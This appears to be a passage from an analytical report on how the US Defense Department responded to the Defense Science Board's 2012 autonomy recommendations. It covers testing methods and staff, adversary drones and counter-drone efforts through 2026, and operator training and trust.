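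The Defense Science Board task force wanted the government to attract experts in artificial intelligence and software, and to keep them by offering career paths and promotions. It also wanted test staff with skills in robotics, networking and systems engineering. This recommendation is missing from the short lists of priorities in the two covering memos and the executive summary, and Zacharias did not address it in his reply to Congress.

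The Board returned to the subject in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which Under Secretary Frank Kendall had commissioned in 2014. The Board found that the military could train people but was at a "serious disadvantage" in keeping them, because companies wanted the same skills. It described the department's experienced autonomy staff as a "currently small but essential cohort".

The remedies in the 2016 study were more specific than those of 2012. The Board recommended that the services create a career identifier for autonomy specialists, put them in the highest band of special pay and offer them bonuses for staying. Military and civilian staff would spend months with companies, and reservists could do their annual training there. Without a career identifier, a personnel office has no way of finding these specialists in its records, so it cannot easily promote or retain them. The Board's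 continued call for one in 2016 suggests that the career paths it wanted in 2012 did not exist, at least for people in uniform.

### Why scripted tests fail

In a traditional test, engineers set up a condition, measure the system's response and compare it with a written specification. After a change, they repeat the test to check that nothing has broken, which is called regression testing. This approach works when each input has one correct output that engineers can specify beforehand.

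An autonomous system may have several acceptable ways to reach a goal. A drone that meets an unexpected storm might go around it, wait or turn back, and the right choice depends on its fuel, its mission and what other aircraft are doing. The task force wanted testers to judge whether the system achieved the mission within its limits, and to collect enough data to understand why it made each decision.

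The number of possible situations is another obstacle. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing each combination once, at one test a minute around the clock, would take about two years. Real conditions such as wind and visibility have many more than two values, and the order of events also matters.

Zacharias gave Congress two more reasons why autonomy was hard to test. Systems that work with people need trials with real operators, which are slow and expensive, so testers can run fewer of them. A system that learns may also behave differently after the test, so the results can become outdated even if no one edits the software.

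The Defense Science Board task force also described a practical problem at test ranges, where safety officers kept unmanned vehicles inside areas based on a scripted path. If a vehicle left the path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. A vehicle could therefore fail a test because it left its path to avoid an obstacle, as it was designed to do.

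Some ranges had more flexible rules for long-range missiles, based on the calculated risk to people and property. Calculating that risk requires a good model of how the missile behaves and fails, and nobody could model autonomous systems well enough to do the same for them. The problem is nearly circular, because engineers need less restricted tests to build such a model.

The executive summary's proposed research program and the fourth chapter's more modest review of existing programs cover much the same five topics:

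- ways to define test cases and expected results when nobody can list every condition or response
- ways to confirm that a system will work with its human supervisor as intended, and to measure the user's trust
- interfaces that show users the basis for a system's decisions
- realistic test environments, including the people at different levels of command who would use the system
- simulation good enough to make such environments meaningful

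The task force expected the results to require better test ranges. It did not say what they would cost.

### The response on testing

The Community of Interest had a working group on testing. Its members also sat on the working group for the Unmanned and Autonomous Systems Test program, which belonged to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center (TRMC). Bornstein told the House Armed Services Committee in written answers that the Community's group had a charter, an investment strategy, a roadmap and five goals.

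The first goal was to develop better tools for writing requirements, so that engineers could find contradictions or untestable requirements before building anything. The second was to have designers produce evidence of the system's correctness as they worked. The third was to accumulate evidence from research, development and operational testing, so that each stage could use the evidence from earlier ones. The fourth was to predict bad behavior while a system was running and recover from it. The fifth was to develop assurance arguments, which explain why the combined evidence justifies confidence in the system.

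These goals only partly overlap with the Board's topics. They barely cover operators' trust or interfaces, which the Community handled under human interaction, and they put more weight on evidence from design and on monitoring after deployment. That emphasis seems sensible, since no affordable set of tests could cover every situation, but it only reduces the problem. A run-time monitor, for instance, needs its own rules for recognizing dangerous behavior, and those rules also need testing.

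The best candidate for the review the Board wanted is a study of how to test autonomous systems and which methods and capabilities needed attention. The TRMC, the Air Force Institute of Technology and the Air Force Test Center sponsored it. Zacharias told the committee that the study responded directly to an inquiry from the Pentagon's head of developmental testing, who worked under USD(AT&L). The office and the subject both fit the Board's recommendation, but he did not link the study to the 2012 report. He also wrote that the testing group had adopted a "continuous/life cycle approach" on the advice of the Board's later study, which was then still unpublished.

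The TRMC also sponsored a 20-month study by Georgia Tech, with a final report due in January 2016. Zacharias and Frank Kelley, the Navy's witness, said it would assess whether the department had the right test infrastructure, and Kelley added that it would propose a schedule of investments. Bornstein, however, said its objective was to evaluate licensing autonomous systems on their "pedigree" as an alternative to certifying them. The witnesses may have been describing two parts of one project or conflating two separate projects.

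Certification shows that a design meets a fixed standard. Under licensing, examiners would approve a system for particular tasks based on its training and record of performance, as a pilot qualifies on one type of aircraft before moving to another. This would suit software that learns, because examiners could extend, restrict or withdraw the license as the software's behavior changed.

The comparison with pilots has limits. Examiners know a good deal about how human skill carries over from one situation to another, and they can assume that a competent pilot will not suddenly start flying differently. A software update can change the behavior of every system that receives it at once. Identical copies could share one record, which would save much testing, but copies that learned separately in the field would gradually diverge.

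According to Bornstein's briefing, there were "no plans to conduct further studies on this subject" once the licensing study was complete. The idea appeared again in the Defense Science Board's 2016 study, which suggested that the way people qualify for jobs might be a "starting point for the research" on learning systems. The Board had finished gathering information in August 2015, before Georgia Tech's final report was due, so its suggestion is not evidence of whether that study found licensing workable.

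### What was missing in 2016

In its second study, the Board found the department's methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts" and said that the department had not yet addressed the research needed to overcome systemic obstacles to the wide use of autonomy. The study came four years after the first report, and after three years of work that officials had described to Congress as responsive.

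The finding is only partly a judgment on the 2012 recommendation, because part of the gap was new. The first report included learning among the technologies to develop, but its testing chapter was mostly about systems that respond unpredictably to their surroundings. By 2016 the Board was more worried about systems that change themselves. Other parts of the gap were familiar, and the 2016 study again called for early testing, better simulation, and a "new paradigm", a phrase close to one the first task force had used.

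The Board proposed using simulation to run thousands of varied cases, followed by real trials at the limits of the system's abilities to check the simulation. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs produce no failures, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only for the mix of conditions in the simulator. The Board noted that some programs built models early on and then failed to update them as the design changed, so the simulation results would apply to an outdated design.

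The Board suggested starting with logistics software. This software is a fair test of the new methods because several delivery plans may be acceptable for the same order, and experts can quickly judge whether a plan is good. Users would try a basic version early, and developers would release and test improvements in small steps. The department's strict division between developmental and operational testing made this difficult because it was designed for a finished product that passed from one to the other.

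The 2016 study assigned the work on learning software to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the developmental testing office. In 2012 the task force had asked USD(AT&L) to create methods for both developmental and operational testing, even though that official did not run the operational test office, whose director reports to the Secretary of Defense.

### Testing rules and staff

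In November 2012, soon after the first report, the department issued Directive 3000.09, an important set of rules on autonomy in weapon systems. According to the 2016 study, the directive requires extensive verification, validation and testing before the department fields an autonomous weapon. The directive also recommends automated regression testing, but notes that it is hard to test every path through software that learns.

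The directive came four months after the Board's report, but the 2016 study attributes it to a comprehensive policy review and does not connect the two. The directive is meant to reduce the chance of unintended attacks, whereas the Board mainly wanted the services to use more autonomy. Because the directive covers weapons, a drone's automatic landing or a planner like IMPACT would not need its special approval unless it were part of a weapon system. The directive also requires rigorous testing but does not provide the methods for it.

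The department reissued the directive in January 2023. In December 2024 it added DoD Manual 5000.101, on the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual is closer to what the Board recommended because it treats testing these systems as a distinct problem, whether or not they are weapons. It was issued twelve years after the recommendation, however, and by then the department had many other reasons to write one because of machine learning.

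The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The services conduct most operational tests, but the office approves their test plans and reports independently on the results. The order therefore left fewer people to check whether a program had followed the new guidance.

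## Adversary use of autonomy, war games and operator training

The fifth chapter of the Defense Science Board's 2012 report covers the use of unmanned systems by potential enemies. The task force warned that this might be the next "knowable" capability surprise, a danger the department could foresee but had not prepared for. It found little evidence of planning or war-gaming against such systems.

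### The warning

More than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones, and many had begun to develop their own. The task force worried most about China, which had shown its first model of an unmanned system at the Zhuhai air show about five years earlier. Every major manufacturer for the Chinese military now had a research center for the technology. China could also export its drones freely, while US rules tightly restricted American sales.

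The task force had thin evidence about China, as it partly admitted. It relied on air-show models, press reports and a Japanese photograph of a drone flying near a Chinese fleet. It wrote that any assessment of China's purchases was "bound to be speculative" and that Chinese technology appeared to lag behind American technology. It also expected the United States to account for about three-quarters of spending on research and testing of unmanned systems over the next decade. The task force called the military significance of China's effort "alarming", but its findings support a request for better intelligence more than they support alarm.

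The task force sketched four ways in which a "symmetric" adversary, a state with similar aims and weapons, might use unmanned systems.

| Scenario | Possible use by the enemy | Task force's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the US mainland | Long-range aircraft, or drones flown from carriers or nearby bases | No significant change in the near or middle term, mainly because the enemy would lack bases |
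| US attack on the enemy's homeland | Finding and perhaps striking carrier groups and supply convoys | A very serious threat |
| Regional war on a third country's territory | Large numbers of small systems, launched from safety across a border | A serious threat, and complex to defend against |
| Before open hostilities | Tracking US ships and troop buildups with cheap, long-endurance aircraft | Could add substantially to US vulnerability at the start of a war |

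### Cheap aircraft and jammed links

According to the task force, weaker enemies such as insurgents arguably stood to gain even more than a rival power. They could build small drones as fast as US forces could destroy them, and each one would cost less to make than to stop. In 2012 the United States had few dedicated defenses against drones apart from fighter aircraft and surface-to-air missiles.

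The Defense Science Board's 2016 study of autonomy described a small drone, sold online for $400, that could carry one kilogram and fly for 18 minutes. If a missile to shoot one down costs $100,000, a defender who fired one at each drone would spend 250 times as much as the attacker. The expense may still be justified if the missile saves an aircraft or a barracks, but the attacker can keep sending drones until the defender runs out of missiles.

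Most of the drones would not need weapons. The task force compared simple drones flying in random patterns to a flock of geese at the end of a runway, because American aircraft would have to operate among them. Drones with cameras could expose troops to ambush. If some could also strike, US units might have to disperse, making it harder to move and concentrate their fire.

A remotely flown drone takes its commands by radio, so a defender can jam them, which usually costs less than firing a missile. An aircraft with more autonomy can keep navigating and searching without those commands, so the task force warned that autonomy would defeat this defense. However, an autonomous drone that depends on GPS is still vulnerable to GPS jamming, which the same chapter calls inexpensive and well known.

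The task force discussed jamming when it considered major powers and cost when it considered weaker enemies. The two problems are worse together, because a defender who cannot jam a swarm has to pay to shoot it down.

### Threat assessments, war games and red teams

The task force recommended that the intelligence community assess the threat from adversary use of autonomy, and that the services develop counter-tactics, use red teams and run more realistic war games. The side playing the enemy in these games was not to limit itself to American equipment or rules of engagement, because it would then tend to find only the attacks that Americans would make.

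The chapter's introduction mentions "four specific recommendations and two cautionary notes", but the closing section lists only three recommendations. The fourth is probably the call, just after the list, for more attention to the weaknesses of US unmanned systems. The chapter explicitly cautions that the best answer to an advanced enemy drone may not be a more advanced American one. The second caution is less clear, but it may be the advice, in the same paragraph, to stay open to novel uses of autonomy.

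In his 2015 statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Greg Zacharias left adversary use of autonomy to the intelligence community. That explains why he didn't discuss threat assessments, but not why he didn't discuss war games and exercises with enemy drones, which the Board had assigned to the services, including his own.

The Air Force did some work on the weaknesses of US systems. Zacharias told the House Armed Services Committee that the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had spent that summer studying the vulnerability of embedded systems, the computers built into equipment. He expected the results to affect autonomous systems but did not link the study to the 2012 report.

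Progress on the intelligence recommendation is almost impossible to judge from outside, because an agency would normally classify a detailed assessment of a rival's drones. A lack of published assessments would not show that analysts had neglected the subject. Exercises are a little easier to follow. The Pentagon had tested defenses against drones in a regular exercise, Black Dart, since 2002, a decade before the report. Black Dart continued after the report, but it mainly tested equipment, whereas the Board wanted war games in which a thinking enemy could use autonomy freely.

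The Defense Science Board was still not satisfied in 2016, when it described the department's knowledge of the subject as fragmented and "often compartmented", meaning that secrecy rules kept people working on attack and people working on defense from learning from each other. It again asked for a standing red team, a higher priority for intelligence on foreign autonomous systems, and autonomous equipment for the units that play the enemy in training. It compared the situation to cyber warfare, where the department had concentrated on offense and later had to spend large sums patching its own systems.

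### The counter-autonomy study

The department then asked the Board for a study devoted to the problem. Inside Defense reported that James MacStravic, the acting acquisition chief, commissioned it in May 2017. It also reported that Michael Griffin, the new under secretary for research and engineering, commissioned it again in a memo of 18 June 2018 and wanted it done in a year. The Board did not finish until September 2020.

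The Defense Science Board's published summary, *Counter Autonomy* (2020), defines counter autonomy as anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission. An attacker might shoot the machine down, confuse its sensors, corrupt the data it learns from, or make its operator stop trusting it. The task force found "very little attention given to countering autonomous systems deployed by adversaries". The major exception was small drones, which the government had many programs to counter.

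Eight years after the first report, the Board again asked for red teams and for an opposing force that could imitate enemy autonomy. It also wanted a single senior official for counter autonomy, with as much authority as the department's autonomy leaders but independent of them. The summary omits the intelligence recommendation as sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Board thought the Defense Intelligence Agency had done what the Board asked of it in 2012.

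The new panel's members included Robin Murphy and James Shields, who had co-chaired the 2012 task force and so had reason to notice if the department had neglected their earlier advice. Zacharias was one of the panel's government advisers. Still, the panel had better access to secret work than any outside critic, and it said that it had "struggled to find programs" with a counter-autonomy focus across the whole government.

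### Small drones force a response

The exception that the panel found is the best evidence that combat experience, rather than the 2012 report, prompted the department to act. The task force had worried about ground, surface and underwater machines as well as aircraft, and about autonomy as well as numbers. If its report had driven the response, some effort should have gone into all of these. The department instead concentrated on small drones, the only one of these threats that its troops had met in combat.

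In the fighting around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters used commercial quadcopters to watch Iraqi troops and drop grenades on them. The United States and its allies controlled the sky, but their fighter jets were of little use against aircraft that small. The 2012 report had warned that small drones launched covertly from the ground might be especially hard to counter, even with American air superiority. The Mosul drones had pilots on the ground, however, so they supported the report's warning about cheap aircraft more than its warning about autonomy.

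The Pentagon created an Army-led joint office for countering small drones in February 2020. Its strategy called for assessing the drone risk at each department location, covering threats from extremists to near-peer states, according to the U.S. Army's *Army to lead new DOD strategy against drone attacks*. The office lasted five years. A comment in Nextgov's *Pentagon stands up new task force to coordinate anti-drone efforts* (2025) says the office had "great intentions" but struggled to compel others.

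In December 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a classified strategy for countering unmanned systems. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon green lights counter drone strategy amid urgent threat* (2024) lists its five lines of effort:

- better detection and tracking of drones
- campaigns against the networks behind them
- a central place for drone defense in doctrine, training and policy
- faster fielding of equipment
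- more attention to unmanned threats in the design of future forces

The third comes close to the Board's request for counter-tactics and realistic exercises. The strategy also commits the department to narrowing the gap between the price of a drone and the price of stopping it, according to UAS Vision's *Austin Signs New Strategy for Countering Effects of Unmanned Systems*. The task force had complained about this gap in 2012, but by 2024 years of drone warfare had made it obvious. The strategy built on the joint office, a senior working group and Replicator 2, a program to defend against small drones, according to the official account in Air University's *Austin signs new strategy for countering unmanned systems*. All three came after the 2012 report.

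In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the joint office and replaced it with Joint Interagency Task Force 401. His memo, which the Small Wars Journal reproduced, has the task force report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and requires a review after 36 months of whether to keep it. The Army leads the task force, but reporting directly to the department's second-highest official should help with the old office's main weakness.

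Much of Joint Interagency Task Force 401's work in 2026 concerned the United States itself. It and the FBI trained police before the World Cup (UAS Magazine, *U.S. Army, FBI expand counter-drone training ahead of 2026 World Cup*). In July it issued a handbook with a common vocabulary for agencies, industry and universities (sUAS News, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-Drone Handbook*, 2026). In October the department picked four laser and microwave systems for the task force to test in an operational setting, according to Newsroom America. These weapons address the cost of firing missiles at drones, since each shot uses electricity instead.

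Getting approval for counter-drone systems was also an obstacle. Newsroom America reported that an October memo ordered faster approvals and required officials who refused a request to document the refusal and send it to the task force. At an August meeting to review the task force's first year, its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said that it had "a ton of work to do" (Vincent (2026), in *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force*).

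### The forecast for the US mainland

The task force was not very worried about drone attacks on the US mainland, but only when the attacker was a rival power. Such an enemy would need carriers, very long-range aircraft or a base somewhere like Cuba, and US air defenses could deal with drones the size of a Predator. This forecast has held, as no rival power has since launched such an attack.

Two pages later in the same chapter, the task force warned that weaker enemies could smuggle in or build cheap drones and fly them over military sites. It expected little military damage from this but thought the public alarm might rival that after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It added that drug cartels and other criminals could also misuse drones.

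This second forecast was closer to what followed, although the alarm has not approached that of 2001. Witnesses have documented hundreds of unexplained drone incursions around the country over the past few years, some of them over strategic military bases, according to Vincent. Investigators have not publicly explained several of the more sophisticated ones, so nobody outside government can say how many involved foreign spies rather than hobbyists. In November 2026 five federal departments agreed on a joint process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone technology, and the Homeland Security secretary said it would help against cartel drones at the southern border (Newsroom America's *DHS and Four Federal Departments Expand Interagency Effort to Counter Drone Threats* (2026)).

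The task force wrongly treated smuggled drones as a weapon of the weak with little military value. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and damaged or destroyed long-range bombers at several air bases. A state had used this cheap method against the kind of target that the task force thought such drones could not seriously harm. The operation did not need carriers or a base in a neighboring country, so adversaries' lack of bases, the main reason for the task force's confidence, offers much less protection than it seemed to.

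### Training crews to work with autonomy

The Defense Science Board task force reported that drone pilots and sensor operators had no high-fidelity training environment, and that crews had cut back on training to keep up with combat missions. The services also disagreed about how much training was enough. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, and the Army took three months for the same position.

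The task force asked for autonomy to be included in military education, war games and exercises before deployment. It also suggested that training could begin before a machine was ready, with a person operating a stand-in for the unfinished software. Crews could then work out how they wanted to use the machine while designers could still change it. Early training matters more for autonomy than for most equipment, because correcting a machine's behavior may require new code, whereas a human crew can change its tactics.

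The 2012 report also recommended training that would "explicitly build trust" and confirm that units could manage with fewer people. These aims can conflict, because an exercise designed to make operators confident is likely to show the machine at its best, while a fair test of staffing has to include software failures that require people to take over. In a footnote to his 2015 statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Zacharias gave a better goal, "appropriate" trust. Trusting a poor system too much leads to accidents, but operators also leave good systems unused when they trust them too little.

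He offered little evidence on war games. He wrote that the research community's part in Future Games 2014, a war-gaming effort with operators, led directly to the first volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, the Air Force's 2015 study of teams of people and machines. Researchers therefore learned something about operations from the game, but the Board had mainly wanted games to teach officers about autonomy. A single event is also little evidence of whether the service's regular war games had changed.

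There is even less evidence on military education. Zacharias said the recommendation covering it was not directly the responsibility of Air Force science and technology. Jonathan Bornstein told the House Armed Services Committee that the Army was writing a 30-year robotics strategy that would include training, but this was still only a plan. In 2020 the Defense Science Board asked the service academies to add counter autonomy to their curricula, a narrower subject than it had raised in 2012.

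### Pilots' trust in the F-16's automatic recovery

The Air Force had much better evidence on trust. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. By November 2015 the Air Force credited the system with saving two pilots and their aircraft.

Researchers studied trust in two stages. In the first, which lasted two years, they worked with test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots as the system neared service in 2014. They looked for lessons from its development and for influences on trust. The second was a four-year field study of how pilots' trust changed as they gained experience with the system. According to Zacharias's written answers to the House Armed Services Committee, the field study also covered attitudes toward future automation, including missile avoidance, refueling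 and autonomous wingmen. The Air Force planned to use the lessons in the F-35's version of the system.

Following pilots for four years is a sound way to study trust, because a single survey cannot show whether confidence grows with use or fades after a false alarm. But Zacharias described no comparison group, so if trust rose, it would be hard to tell whether this was because pilots had flown with the system or because they had heard that it saved a colleague.

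The lessons may also not apply easily to other machines. Collision avoidance acts for a few seconds, when the alternative is probably a crash, and the pilot can soon see whether it worked. An autonomous wingman would make decisions throughout a mission, many with no obvious right answer. The project also measured trust in a working system, while the Board had asked for training techniques that would create trust. Its results could help instructors design such training, but the study did not fulfill the recommendation.

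### One feedback channel for all the services

The task force also wanted a "unified" mechanism for operators in every service to report how autonomous systems behaved in training and on missions, so that designers could find problems common to several kinds of system. This is the easiest training recommendation to check, because it only requires finding out whether such a mechanism exists.

At the 2015 hearing, James Langevin asked the witnesses how well they were coordinating investment and lessons learned across the services. Frank Kelley pointed to his new office, which covered only the Navy and Marine Corps. Bornstein pointed to the Autonomy Community of Interest and its workshop the following week on simulation, testing and trust. He said the services were sharing ideas "at least at the S&T [science and technology] level".

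Both brought together officials and researchers, but neither was the channel the Board had described. Neither witness mentioned a way for a drone crew or a robot operator to file a report that all the services would see, so the channel probably did not exist three years after the recommendation. Whether the services built one later is unconfirmed. Without such a channel, a soldier who found that a robot's software misjudged steep slopes could tell the Army, but a Marine using the same software might have to discover the fault again.
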